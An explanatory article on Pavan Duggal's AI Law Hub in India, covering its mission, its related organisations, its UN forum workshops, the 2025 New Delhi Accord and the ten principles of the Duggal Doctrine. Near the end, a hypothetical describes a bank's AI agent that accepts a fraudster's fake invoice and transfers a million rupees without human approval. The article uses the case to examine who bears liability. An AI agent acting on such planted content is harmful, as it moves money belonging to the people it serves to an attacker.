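# Pavan Duggal and the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub

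## What the Hub is and how it fits among Duggal's organisations

The Artificial Intelligence Law Hub, or AI Law Hub, is an Indian organisation for the study of the law and policy governing artificial intelligence. Its head is Pavan Duggal, an advocate at the Supreme Court of India who specialises in cyberlaw (the law of computers, networks, electronic data and conduct on the internet). The Hub is named on workshops at two United Nations forums and listed as a co-organiser of summits in New Delhi in 2025 and 2026. It is one of about a dozen bodies in which Duggal holds a leading post.

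According to LinkedIn's *Dr. Pavan Duggal* (2023), Duggal has been an advocate since October 1988 and opened his own firm, Pavan Duggal Associates, in January 1998. Two years later, India passed the Information Technology Act 2000, its main statute on electronic commerce and computer crime. He later prepared a Supreme Court petition against three sections of the Act for the society Common Cause. His instructor profile on Udemy, a marketplace for online courses, also lists training sessions for judges and officers of the International Court of Justice in May 2019.

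### Mission

The Artificial Intelligence Law Hub page is on the website of a cyberlaw conference that Duggal directs. It starts from his definition of AI law as "the emerging sub-discipline, within the Cyberlaw umbrella" that deals with the legal, policy and regulatory issues of the AI ecosystem as a whole.

Duggal's definition places AI law under cyberlaw, so an AI dispute starts from cyberlaw's existing rules. These cover personal data, computer crime, electronic evidence, national courts' jurisdiction over conduct on a network, and platforms' duties when users post unlawful content. A deepfake becomes a question of platform liability and computer crime, and a model that leaks customer records becomes a data protection case.

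AI law fits less neatly under cyberlaw when the harm has little to do with networks. A surgical robot that injures a patient raises questions of product liability and medical negligence, and few lawyers in those fields would call their subject cyberlaw. Duggal's own work also extends beyond network-related issues. *Regulatory & Governance Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, his set of slides on AI and auditing, covers New York City's requirement of bias audits for hiring software, which is at least as much employment law as cyberlaw.

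AI law can fall under cyberlaw even if existing cyberlaw is inadequate. In *AILaw*, an online course, Duggal argues that current law often falls short and that AI needs dedicated provisions within cyberlaw. By May 2026 he was asking for a dedicated statute, according to The Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*. The two positions are compatible, since a separate AI statute could still count as part of cyberlaw. But in that case, defining AI law as part of cyberlaw reflects who studies the subject and how they approach it more than where the rules should sit.

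The Hub's stated job is to "track, study, examine and facilitate" AI law, and the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub page gives four things to follow:

- legal developments, as a body of AI law takes shape;
- legal concepts and cases that people put forward for regulating AI activity;
- changing social norms about AI that could affect its regulation;
- the ethical consequences of AI, and ways to bring them within the law.

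Following cases and proposals is ordinary legal research. Norms and ethics are harder to follow because the researcher has to guess which expectations will become enforceable duties. For example, many people think a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine, and a legislature may or may not make that a rule. The page is undated, but its remark that these are "very early days" would fit 2018 or 2019.

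*Organizers*, a page on which the organisers of the 2025 summit in New Delhi introduced themselves, describes the Hub more fully. Tracking is still the core of the Hub's work, and the page specifies that this covers landmark judgments, legislative trends and regulatory proposals at national and international level. It also adds a list of subjects: algorithmic accountability (who answers for what a system does), bias and discrimination, transparency, explainability (whether a person can learn why a system reached its decision), data privacy and human oversight. These subjects divide what the older page listed only as ethics into questions on which a legislature could write rules.

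The organisers wrote this description in the past tense, as an account of what the Hub did "during the Summit". They name no judgment, bill or report that it examined, so the passage reads more like a mission statement than a record of work. Duggal's slides, made after GPT-4's release in 2023, are a little more specific. They list three Hub projects: legal principles to enable AI for public good, legally enforceable ethical standards for AI, and a study of AI and cybersecurity subtitled "the uneasy legal marriage". Duggal promises other projects in the slides but gives no dates, authors or results for these three.

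### Launch date and leadership

The best available date for the Hub's beginning is June 2018, when Duggal became its chief executive, according to his LinkedIn profile. His Udemy profile, from early 2026, also says "est. 2018". Both dates come from Duggal himself, and the Hub may not have launched in the same month he took the post.

No launch notice for the Hub has turned up. The obvious occasion for one was the cyberlaw conference that Duggal held in New Delhi from 14 to 16 November 2018, five months after the date on LinkedIn. Its theme was "Working towards a Cyber Secure, Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem". Seven of the 54 sessions on the agenda had artificial intelligence in the title, on matters from ethics and privacy to consumers and human rights, and none announced a new organisation. The brochure, *International Conference On Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity* (2018), credits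 Duggal with pioneering work in AI law and gives his post at the Blockchain Law Epicentre, which he had taken up that February, but doesn't mention the Hub.

Outsiders' accounts from the following months also don't mention the Hub. One speaker in November 2018, Monika Zalnieriute of the University of New South Wales, met Duggal to discuss joint projects. Her research centre's report of the trip, Allens Hub's *Hub strengthening its relationships with universities in India*, mentions Duggal's online Cyberlaw University as a possible partner but no AI law body. In March 2019 Duggal spoke in a plenary session on a global treaty to regulate AI, but Rai's *ILNU Conducts ICJE Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) introduces him through two of his other organisations. The earliest dated outside mention of the Hub, which may have started in June 2018, is a workshop proposal for the 2019 Internet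 Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. The forum's *IGF 2019 WS 167 Artificial Intelligence Law Ethics Emerging Challenges* (2019) lists the Hub as organiser.

Duggal usually calls himself Chief Executive of the Hub, as he does on LinkedIn, on Udemy and in the auditing slides. The speakers' list for GSAIET (2025), the New Delhi summit, instead gives his title as "Chief Evangelist, AI Law Hub". This may be a slip, because he uses that title at another of his bodies, the Metaverse Law Nucleus. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation*, a session page of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes him more vaguely as "heading" the Hub. *Pavan Duggal*, his board member page at the ethics foundation Globethics, uses the same verb.

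None of these sources calls Duggal the founder of the Hub, although his biographies use the word freely for his other organisations. The Globethics page describes him as founder of the International Commission on Cyber Security Law and of Cyberlaw University, and the Udemy profile describes him as Founder-President of an AI law institute. The Udemy profile also lists the Hub in a table of the "institutional architecture he built", and no source names anyone else as its creator. He probably set it up himself, but the evidence only supports calling him its head.

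Neither the Hub's page nor Duggal's profiles give its legal form, staff, members or funding. Internet Governance Forum records for the 2019 proposal list Duggal under the private sector, not civil society. That may reflect how he saw his own position, but it doesn't establish the Hub's.

### The related organisations

The table covers the main organisations around the Hub. Their purposes come from each organisation's own page, or from Duggal's Udemy profile if it has no page. The dates are when Duggal started his role at each, according to his LinkedIn profile.

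| Organisation | Purpose | Duggal's role | Role began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavan Duggal Associates | Law firm for technology law: advice, policy work, disputes | Founder and Chairman | January 1998 |
| Cyberlaws.Net | Cyberlaw consultancy | President | 1998 |
| International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime and Cybersecurity | Annual conference in New Delhi | Founder and Conference Director | March 2014 |
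| International Commission on Cyber Security Law | Policy dialogue and research on cyberlaw and cybersecurity law | Founder and Chairman | January 2015 |
| Blockchain Law Epicentre | Collecting and tracking blockchain law; consultancy | Chief Mentor | February 2018 |
| Cyberlaw University | Online courses in cyberlaw and related subjects | Founder and Honorary Chancellor | Not given |
| Metaverse Law Nucleus | Legal questions of virtual worlds, including AI-driven avatars | Chief Evangelist | Not given |
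| Global AI Law and Governance Institute | Research and training in AI law, with a Global South emphasis | Founder-President | Not given |

Duggal created several of these bodies in the same way, by naming the legal problems of a new technology and founding an organisation for them. The Epicentre, which is four months older than the Hub, is the most similar to it. On its introductory page, *About Blockchain Law*, Duggal defines blockchain law as the study of "legal, policy and regulatory issues" about digital ledgers. He uses the same three adjectives for AI law. The Epicentre's plans are more commercial, though. Its twelve objectives include legal consultancy for businesses and others in the blockchain field, and help for countries that want to draft blockchain legislation, while the Hub's page offers no services.

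Sources also use the names interchangeably. The 2018 cyberlaw conference's brochure lists Cyberlaws.Net and the law firm as its organisers, and the International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity's *Final Outcome Document ICCC 2019* (2019) lists the same two for 2019. But the home page of the International Commission on Cyber Security Law names the Commission as the conference's organiser. Digital Watch's *Emerging cybersecurity law and its impact on information society* (2019) credits an April 2019 workshop jointly to the Commission and Cyberlaws.Net, with Duggal as moderator. An event under one of these names is therefore good evidence that Duggal was behind it, but much weaker evidence that a separate organisation was involved.

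This matters most for the Global AI Law and Governance Institute (the Institute), because its remit is hard to tell apart from the Hub's. According to the summit's *Organizers* page, the Institute tracks AI jurisprudence and legislative trends and studies accountability, explainability and human oversight. The Hub's entry on the same page covers all of these too, but the Institute's entry puts more emphasis on training and on bringing together people from different professions.

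The entry abbreviates the institute's name as GAILGI in its heading and GALGI in the text below, though both plainly refer to one body. The table of institutions in Duggal's Udemy profile lists him in one row as Founder-President of GAILGI and in another as "Leader" of a Global AI Accountability Law & Governance Institute, whose purpose is to connect legal frameworks with governance mechanisms. Shorter versions of his biography on the same page include only GAILGI. Most likely the institute changed its name and the table kept both versions, but the profile treats them as two institutes and nothing in it rules that out.

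Duggal is also founder and director of a similarly named institute, the Institute on Cyberlaw and Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), whose page is on the same conference website as the Hub's. Its mission is education, research, policy advocacy and international collaboration. Its "proposed" activities include certificate courses, a peer-reviewed journal and a legal clinic to advise start-ups on AI ethics. It is unclear whether ICAI later became the Institute or remained a plan.

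### The cyberlaw conference and its 2025 outcome document

The conference is the longest-running forum in this group. Its twelfth edition was held in New Delhi from 19 to 21 November 2025, which is consistent with a first edition in 2014. The 2018 brochure gave an expected attendance of more than 750, and Duggal's Udemy profile now puts yearly attendance at about 1,500.

By 2025 AI dominated the conference's programme. The theme was the opportunities and challenges of the AI ecosystem, and on the last day the participants adopted an outcome document, which records a meeting's recommendations and has no legal force of its own. Such documents were routine for the conference by then, with one dating from as early as 2019. Globethics, on whose board Duggal sits, hosts the 2025 document.

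The International Conference on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity's *Outcome Document* (2025) contains 73 recommendations: 18 for the conference itself, 24 for the United Nations and other international bodies, and 31 for governments and everyone else. The recommendations for international bodies include a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, an AI ombudsperson to receive complaints from individuals, a United Nations registry of national reports on AI risks and incidents, and an annual index ranking countries by how far they follow global AI standards.

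Governments should pass AI legislation with clear rules on liability, including who bears the burden of proof when a system causes harm. They should require independent audits of high-risk systems and set up national AI safety boards to investigate accidents and near misses, much as air accident investigators do. Several of these are familiar policy ideas, but most get a single long sentence, with no costs, no order of priority and little on how the proposals would work together. For instance, an international ombudsperson and a national safety board could easily end up investigating the same incident.

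The recommendations to the conference itself are odder. The first is to formally record its appreciation for Duggal, its director. The sixth is to develop binding international standards to protect children from manipulative design and AI-powered profiling, though a private conference has no power to set such standards. The fifteenth is to monitor, document and analyse court decisions and developments in AI governance around the world. This is nearly the same as the task described on the Hub's own page, but the document does not mention the Hub.

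## Workshops at United Nations forums, and publications

### The 2019 proposal to the Internet Governance Forum

In 2019 the Hub proposed a workshop on AI law and ethics, number 167, for that year's Internet Governance Forum in Berlin, but the forum didn't accept it. *IGF 2019 Workshop Selection Results* (Internet Governance Forum, 2019) lists every accepted workshop, including the few that had to merge with another, and number 167 is not among them. The event's timetable of data governance workshops (Internet Governance Forum, 2019) doesn't include it either.

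The proposal is still the most detailed account of what the Hub wanted to discuss in its early days. The version on the Internet Governance Forum website has five policy questions, which in plainer words are:

1. How should countries regulate AI at international level?
2. Does AI need legal recognition?
3. Can ethical and legal frameworks deal with the ethical side of what AI does?
4. How can the law regulate cybercrime that involves AI?
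5. What should happen when AI is misused or breaches cybersecurity?

The second question is whether the law should give an AI system its own legal status, as it does a company. The third and fifth depend on the answer, because the third refers to "acts done by" AI and the fifth to breaches "by" AI, as if the system were the wrongdoer. Courts would normally look for a person or company that built, sold or used the system, so anyone who answers no to the second question has to reword the other two.

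The last two questions overlap. Someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's network commits a crime and causes a security breach. But criminal law deals with the intruder, while cybersecurity law sets duties for the hospital, such as protecting its systems and reporting the breach.

In its description of the workshop, the Hub also raised bias, citing documented cases of algorithms picking it up from their data. None of the five questions covers bias, and the Hub listed no law, court case or draft treaty for participants to discuss. The Hub argued that governing the internet now means dealing with AI. It also argued that AI could help govern the internet, but gave no example of how.

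The format was a 90-minute round table with three speakers: Duggal, Globethics founder Christoph Stückelberger, and Salma Abassi, listed under civil society. Duggal was also to be moderator, online moderator and rapporteur (who writes up the session). The promised outcome was to "suggest practical approaches" to the legal and ethical issues, with no mention of a paper or draft text.

The published results give no reasons for individual rejections, but places were scarce. The forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the programme, limited each of three themes to about 20 workshops. The numbers on the accepted list run up to 421, which suggests several hundred proposals. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 Participation and Programme Statistics* lists 64 workshops in the final programme.

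According to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 Workshop Submission and Review Process* (2019), each proposal's score was the average of the members' grades, and plans for interaction between speakers and participants counted for 15%. In its plan, the Hub wrote little more than that the workshop would be interactive and encourage participation. Having one person in four roles is also unlikely to have helped the proposal's score.

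The subject itself was not an obstacle, since the committee accepted a workshop called "Beyond Ethics Councils: How to really do AI governance" and another on whether data governance by AI puts human rights at risk. Both were narrower than the Hub's workshop, which covered regulation, legal status, ethics, crime and security in an hour and a half.

### Session 518 at the WSIS Forum

Five years later, the Hub did get a session at another United Nations meeting, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum, a yearly event on digital policy and development hosted by the ITU. ITU lists the Hub as organiser of session 518, "Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation - Developments & Trends", on 31 May 2024. It had 45 minutes, in a room at the ITU in Geneva and online.

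Five people were on the panel, which left nine minutes each if nobody in the audience spoke:

- Pavan Duggal, as moderator;
- Alfredo Ronchi, a professor at Politecnico di Milano and secretary general of the EC MEDICI Framework;
- Fadi Daou, executive director of Globethics;
- Saakshar Duggal, a Delhi High Court advocate with a master's degree in AI law and intellectual property, who advises Cyberlaw University;
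- Drishyaa Duggal, a psychology student and an associate of the cyberlaw conference.

Three of the five held posts in Duggal's organisations, and a fourth runs the foundation whose board includes him. ITU lists all three Duggals as remote panellists, so probably only Ronchi and Daou attended in person.

What they argued is unknown. The ITU page is an agenda entry written in advance. It shows four attached documents but doesn't name them. They could be speaker biographies, since one file on ITU's website from the 2023 forum is a profile of Duggal. The session is also absent from ITU's *Session Outcomes*, a list of the 2024 sessions that have outcome documents. It may still have taken place, since its absence shows only that no result was published there.

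Duggal's biography on the session page includes one opinion he gave as head of the Hub on a different occasion. He expected AI, blockchain and connected devices to change the courts "dramatically by 2030". He thought clients would arrive with the data analysis already done and would need lawyers to guide them through it. This forecast is about the legal profession and has little to do with how to regulate AI.

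### What changed between 2019 and 2024

The description of session 518 opens with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released less than three weeks earlier. It then raises the questions of how much AI regulation exists around the world, what its main features are, and how AI law will develop to deal with hallucination and fake information, security breaches, cybercrime, transparency, accountability, liability, ethics, and "AI and psychology". The last item was probably Drishyaa Duggal's topic, since her talks at earlier forums were on the psychology of internet users.

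In 2024 the Hub covered ethics, cybercrime and security breaches, as it had in 2019. Its question about regulation changed from how AI ought to be regulated internationally to what rules countries already had. Most countries were still waiting, according to the session page, but some had passed dedicated laws.

Hallucination is the clearest new issue from generative AI. A language model can produce a false statement that reads as confidently as a true one, without anyone having written it or intended to deceive. Law on false statements usually starts with who made the statement and what they knew, and both are hard to establish here. The 2019 questions include nothing equivalent, because the concern then was biased decisions and attacks on networks.

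Transparency is new to the Hub's list, but the problem is older than generative AI. People denied loans by scoring algorithms already had trouble finding out why. Accountability and liability were already implicit in the 2019 question on legal recognition, which is partly about who pays for harm. The 2024 description mentions neither legal recognition, which Duggal still argues for, nor bias.

### Similar workshops under other names

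Session 518 was one of a series of workshops that Duggal or his organisations had been running at the WSIS Forum since at least 2017, mostly without using the Hub's name.

| Date | Workshop | Listed organiser | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Cyberlaw, Cyber Security Law, Internet of Things and Emerging Global Trends | Pavan Duggal Associates | Not in the title |
| 8 April 2019 | Emerging Cyber Security Law and its impact on Information Society | International Commission on Cyber Security Law and Cyberlaws.Net | One of three technologies in the description |
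| 26 April 2022 | Round Table on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity | Cyberlaws.Net and Pavan Duggal Associates | Not in the title |
| 15 May 2023 | Artificial Intelligence, Internet of Things, Blockchains and Metaverse and Law (session 506) | Cyberlaw University | One of four technologies in the title |
| 2023 | Round Table on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity (session 523) | The cyberlaw conference, the Commission and Cyberlaw University | One of three technologies in the description |
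| 31 May 2024 | Artificial Intelligence and Its Regulation (session 518) | The Hub | The whole subject |

Session 506 most closely resembles the Hub's own. ITU's *Artificial Intelligence, Internet of Things, Blockchains and Metaverse and Law* (2023) describes an hour-long session, with seven panelists, on legal, business, social and governance problems across all four technologies. Four of the panelists, including Duggal, were also on the Hub's panel a year later. That panel's fifth member, Daou, came from Globethics, which Stückelberger had represented in 2023. The page for session 506 links to the Hub's website.

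Duggal could therefore have run the 2023 workshop as a Hub event, or the 2024 one as a Cyberlaw University event, with almost the same panel. He may have chosen the organizer by subject, since only the 2024 session was about AI alone.

The other 2023 workshop, ITU's *Round Table on Cyberlaw, Cybercrime & Cybersecurity*, had much less on AI. It was mostly about cybercrime and working from home during the pandemic, and its one sentence on AI also covers the Internet of Things and blockchains. The same sentence, with the same noun missing after "legal, policy and regulatory", appears in ITU's *Emerging Cyber Security Law and its impact on Information Society* (2019), which predates ChatGPT.

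An outside account of the April 2019 workshop, by Digital Watch, reported that Duggal described a fragmented set of national cyberlaws and connected the growing number of data breaches to unsettled questions of accountability and liability. No such account has been found of the Hub's session. No other session in the Hub's name has been found at either forum, though one in 2025 or 2026 is possible.

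### Books, courses and frameworks

No book, report or journal issued by the Hub has been found. The closest is the New Delhi Accord, the outcome document of the 2025 summit that the Hub organised with Duggal's law firm and the Institute. The books on AI law are Duggal's own, and the courses belong to Cyberlaw University.

The count of Duggal's books in his ITU biographies rose from 192 in May 2023 to 199 a year later, and his Udemy profile gives 203 in early 2026. The total includes e-books. The Udemy profile is promotional, and its entries for the AI books mostly list topics and include little of the reasoning.

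*Artificial Intelligence Agents and Law* (2024) is about AI systems that enter contracts, carry out transactions and deal with other systems without direct human involvement, and it covers agency, authority and liability. These terms come from the law of human agents. An employee who buys goods for a company binds the company if the purchase was within the employee's authority, and may be personally liable if it wasn't. Software has no money to pay damages, so a supplier who receives a mistaken order from an AI agent needs a claim against someone else.

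In the profile, Duggal says the legal status of AI agents "remains entirely undefined in most global jurisdictions". That may be true, but the law still applies to their actions. India's Information Technology Act 2000 already attributes an automated message to the person on whose behalf the system was programmed. This works well for a program that reorders printer paper. The case for new rules is stronger for an agent that negotiates its own terms and agrees to something its user never considered, because the existing rule suits it less well.

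The profile credits *Law and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with the idea of "hallucination liability", meaning legal responsibility for content that an AI system makes up. The Hub put this problem on its WSIS agenda a year later. Some cases hardly need a new concept. If an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy and a customer relies on it, the airline can be liable under ordinary law on misleading statements. The case is harder when a chatbot invents a criminal record for a private citizen, because the developer didn't know of the statement and the user who asked may have believed it. The profile doesn't explain how Duggal would divide responsibility between them.

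His two books from 2025 are broader. He released *AGI and Law* at the New Delhi summit in July. The profile describes it only as a treatise on how to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Duggal also calls for special oversight boards as AGI comes closer. Such a board would need a legal test for which systems it covers, and he doesn't propose one in the profile.

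*Regulating AI Vortex: The Duggal Doctrine* followed in November, at the cyberlaw conference. The subtitle refers to the ten principles for AI legislation that Duggal presented at the July summit. The profile calls the book a "philosophical and practical manifesto" and says it has circulated in legislative briefings, but doesn't name a legislature.

Duggal also released two shorter policy documents in early 2026, the AI Accountability Framework 2026 and the Duggal Agentic AI Liability Framework. Both address the "black box problem", in which people affected by an AI system's decision can't understand or challenge it. According to the profile, the proposed remedies include transparency requirements, audits of algorithms, penalties and a separate AI board for each sector. The Hub's mission describes this sort of work, but Duggal issued the frameworks in his own name.

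Cyberlaw University's courses include Artificial Intelligence Law, AI and Regulation, a master class and an international certification course. Duggal's ITU and Udemy profiles give student numbers only for all the university's courses together, not for AI separately. The ITU biographies give 28,500 students in 2023 and 31,500 in 2024, and the Udemy profile gives 32,500. The ITU biographies say these students subscribed to the courses, whereas the Udemy profile says they completed them. The steady rise suggests a single running count, most likely of enrolments, and the number who finished a course could be much lower.

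## The 2025 New Delhi summit, its Accord and the Duggal Doctrine

The Hub's largest known activity is its part in the Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Tech Law and Governance (GSAIET), a one-day meeting in New Delhi on 24 July 2025. Cyberlaw University joined the Hub, Pavan Duggal Associates and the Institute as academic partner, according to Cyberlaw Books' *GSAIET 2025*, a page on a website that carries the summit's own material. Duggal chaired the event. The New Delhi Accord and the ten principles of the Duggal Doctrine date from that day.

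### The summit

The fullest account, Digital Terminal's *Dr. Pavan Duggal Leads Historic Legal Dialogue on AI and Emerging Tech*, is on an Indian technology news site but reads like an organisers' announcement. After an inauguration, the summit had six sessions:

1. AI law, policy and governance, and trends in regulating emerging technology
2. Issues and challenges in AI governance
3. AI accountability and liability
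4. AI in cybersecurity, crime and autonomous defence
5. Fundamental rights, competition and intellectual property
6. Quantum computing, the metaverse, decentralised technology, and software for legal and compliance work

The organisers had planned more room for the subjects in the last session. *The Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Tech Law & Governance 2025*, a notice from the International Year of Quantum Science and Technology before the event, lists one theme for quantum and decentralised technology and another for legal and compliance software. At the summit, both themes shared one session with the metaverse, while general AI governance filled two sessions.

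More than 40 people spoke. Rajiv Mani, Secretary of the law ministry's Legislative Department, and Rabindra Narayan Behera, a Member of Parliament, joined Duggal at the inauguration. Speakers from abroad included Jaap van den Herik, a professor of law and computer science at Leiden University, and Axel Lehmann of the World Federation of Scientists. Alfredo Ronchi, Fadi Daou, Christoph Stückelberger and Saakshar Duggal, who also took part in Duggal's United Nations workshops, attended too. Digital Terminal summarises only the three inaugural speeches, so it is unclear what anyone argued in the six sessions.

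There is little evidence of what the Hub did at the summit. The pre-summit notice describes it as a platform for tracking AI regulation, which is its usual mission and not a summit task. Cyberlaw Books' *About GSAIET 2025* gives an email address in the Hub's name for registration and enquiries, but lists the law firm beside it as the organisation. No report mentions the Hub running a session or submitting a paper.

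The organisers' claims about results also need care. Cyberlaw Books' *Outcomes and Legacy* lists a consensus statement, a volume of proceedings, a directory of participants with signed cooperation agreements, and new working groups on AI liability, quantum law and digital rights. The pre-summit notice promised the same four things in the same order. *Outcomes and Legacy* describes them in the past tense but names no partner to any agreement and no member of any working group. It places the working groups under the Institute, not the Hub.

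### What the New Delhi Accord recommends

No full text of the Accord has been found, so this account of its contents relies on Duggal's profile and news reports. Digital Terminal describes it as a collection of the main recommendations from the summit's sessions. The available sources also give three specific points.

The Accord endorses the Duggal Doctrine, according to Duggal's Udemy profile. It also recommends a Global AI Governance Council headquartered in New Delhi. Digital Terminal's *GSAIET 2026 Brings Together Global Leaders to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that the Accord commits to further summits.

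The Council would have a Plenary Assembly, an Executive Bureau and an advisory board of scientific, ethical and technical experts. Many international organisations have a similar structure, in which a small body handles business between meetings of the full membership. In the profile, Duggal says the Council would be affiliated with the United Nations, draft model legislation and monitor AI risks.

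He doesn't say whether the members would be states, companies or individuals. This matters because an assembly of states could adopt a model law that governments had already negotiated, while an assembly of experts could only publish one and leave governments to decide whether to use it. Affiliation would also need the United Nations' agreement. The profile, from early 2026, still lists the Council as a plan.

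In May 2026, Duggal launched a different body, the International AI Accountability Forum, in New Delhi. Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions* describes a charter with nine organs and a governing council of 21 seats, 12 of them for member states from the Global South. The article names no state that has joined and doesn't say whether the Forum replaces the proposed Council.

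### The Accord's standing

The Accord is the outcome document of a private summit. No source lists its signatories or describes a vote, and nothing suggests that any speaker had authority to commit a government. The organisers call it a consensus text, which probably means the participants accepted it without a recorded objection.

Cyberlaw Books' *Dr. Pavan Duggal's Role as Chair and Convenor* names Duggal as "Drafting Lead" of the proposed outcome document and describes the process as modelled on treaty negotiations. The comparison is weak, because states negotiating a treaty send delegates with instructions, argue over successive drafts and then decide separately whether to ratify. GSAIET lasted one day, and its panels were supposed to supply recommendations for the document, so either much of the text existed beforehand or someone put it together very quickly.

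The Accord's endorsement of the Doctrine is also weak evidence of independent support, because Duggal chaired the summit, presented the ten principles in his keynote and led the drafting of the Accord. Even so, some of the other participants may well have agreed with the principles.

The claim of government backing has grown as it has been repeated. Digital Terminal wrote that the summit took place with the support of the Legislative Department, which it calls the Department of Legislative Affairs. Duggal's Udemy profile goes further and says the department backed the Accord itself. A ministry can send a speaker to a conference, or lend its name to one, without having read the document the conference produces. Mani's own speech favoured self-regulation and minimal law, which is hard to reconcile with ten principles for new legislation. No ministry statement adopting the Accord has turned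 up.

Sources also differ on where the text was sent. The profile lists the United Nations and the secretariats of two regional groups, SAARC in South Asia and ASEAN in Southeast Asia. Cyberlaw Books lists the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD. The organisers may have sent it to all of them. However, anyone can send a document to an international organisation, and neither source reports a reply.

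The Accord is easy to confuse with the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which came out of a summit that India's government hosted in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the Declaration: 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. The Declaration isn't binding either, as Casovan (2026) points out in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Unlike the Declaration, the Accord has no known government endorsements.

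The two also differ in content. The Declaration is mostly about voluntary cooperation on access to AI, skills, research and energy efficiency. It doesn't mention liability, legal personhood or the Duggal Doctrine.

Duggal (2026), in *The End of Algorithmic Colonialism*, treats the Declaration as separate from the Accord. He gives a lower count of 86 countries and two organisations, which may predate later endorsements. Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026), a report on another meeting that Duggal convened, distinguishes the two less clearly and lists both texts among instruments "already adopted by the Global South". That description overstates the Accord's standing and fits the Declaration poorly, since Germany and Japan endorsed it.

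### The ten principles of the Duggal Doctrine

Duggal intends the Doctrine as a starting point for any country that wants to write an AI law. His profile gives the principles as a single list, which the table groups by function.

| Purpose | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility | Algorithmic Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for how their algorithms work, the data they use and the results |
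| Assign responsibility | Liability Attribution | Clear rules on whether the developer, deployer, operator or AI system is responsible for harm |
| Assign responsibility | Supply-Chain Accountability | Legal responsibility for several parties along the chain, from developers to platforms |
| Shape system design | Accountability-by-Design | Audit features and ways of explaining decisions, built in from the start |
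| Shape system design | Transparency and Explainability | Decisions that the people affected can understand, above all where rights or livelihoods are at stake |
| Shape system design | Human-Centric Governance | Protection of human dignity, autonomy and agency wherever AI is in use |
| Settle jurisdiction | Digital Sovereignty | National law applies to AI deployed in the country, wherever it comes from |
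| Settle jurisdiction | Cross-Border Accountability | Rules on jurisdiction, mutual recognition agreements and international arbitration |
| Prepare for change | AGI Preparedness | Safety boards, advance notice and global coordination before artificial general intelligence arrives |
| Prepare for change | Future-Proof and Principle-Based Regulation | Regular updates in place of rigid statutory detail |

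The three principles on responsibility differ, though they overlap. Algorithmic Accountability concerns who must explain themselves, even if nobody has suffered a loss. Liability Attribution concerns who pays after harm. Supply-Chain Accountability rules out placing all responsibility on a single company at the end of the chain.

Accountability-by-Design borrows from "privacy by design", the idea that engineers should build data protection into a system rather than add it after a complaint. It also supports the transparency principle, because nobody can explain a decision if the system kept no record of it. Human-Centric Governance is the vaguest of the ten principles. It could justify a right to have a person review a decision, or a ban on some uses of AI, but Duggal specifies neither in the profile.

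Duggal argues that AI systems are currently governed by the law of the country where their developers live, wherever the systems are used, and that this has to end. He overstates the problem, since the European Union's AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and few lawyers would doubt that India could do the same. His stronger point is that a system trained in one country, hosted in a second and sold by a company from a third may harm someone in a fourth who has no realistic way of getting compensation. The Digital Sovereignty principle also supports India building its own AI, but that is industrial policy and wouldn't help such a person.

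The last principle is in tension with some of the others. Flexible rules stay useful longer than detailed ones, but a bank or software company can't easily price a risk if the rule about who pays keeps changing. A legislature could set liability rules in the statute and leave technical standards to regulations, which are quicker to update. The short descriptions in Duggal's profile don't make this distinction.

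### An illustration: a harmful transfer by a bank's AI agent

A hypothetical case shows how far the principles go. A bank in Mumbai lets business customers pay their suppliers through an AI agent developed by a foreign company. A fraudster emails one customer a fake invoice with a new account number. The agent accepts the number as genuine and sends the fraudster 1 million rupees without asking anyone. The customer wants the money back.

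Under the Digital Sovereignty principle, Indian law would apply to the agent because the bank deployed it in India. This adds little to the customer's claim against the bank, which is in India anyway, but it matters more for a claim against the foreign developer. An Indian judgment against a company with no assets in India still has little practical effect unless a court elsewhere enforces it. The Cross-Border Accountability principle addresses this through mutual recognition and arbitration, but these would require the other country to sign an agreement or the developer to accept arbitration.

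The principles on design would help the customer prove what happened. The bank and the developer should have a log of what the agent read and why it chose that account, and be able to explain it in terms the customer can follow. Human-Centric Governance might also support asking a person to approve large payments to new accounts. The principle doesn't set a threshold for "large", and an agent that asks about every payment saves little time.

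The principles on responsibility should decide who pays, but they don't settle the question. Both companies have to answer for the agent under Algorithmic Accountability, and Supply-Chain Accountability suggests that both may owe something. Liability Attribution requires a clear rule but doesn't supply one. Suppose the bank refunds the customer in full and then tries to recover the money from the developer. If the law splits the loss equally, each pays 500,000 rupees. If it enforces a contract that caps the developer's liability at 200,000, the bank bears the other 800,000. A court that blamed only the developer's poor training of the agent might make the developer pay everything. All three results are compatible with the ten principles, unless "multi-actor" responsibility excludes the last.

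The principles also leave open whether the customer has to prove carelessness, and whether she should share the loss if she ignored the bank's warnings about fake invoices. The remaining two principles have almost no bearing on her claim, because AGI Preparedness is about much more capable systems and Future-Proof Regulation is advice to legislators.

Existing law doesn't give a precise answer either. Probir Roy Chowdhury, a partner at the Indian law firm JSA, says in the firm's *Legal Checkpoints for AI Agents Now Mission Critical, Say Experts* (2026) that liability generally falls on the developer or operator, because Indian law doesn't treat AI agents as persons. Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* calls the liability of developers and deployers in India unclear. The problem also arises outside India. In 2026, IMDA, Singapore's regulator for the information and media sectors,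 set up a working group on who should bear losses when agents act unexpectedly despite safeguards.

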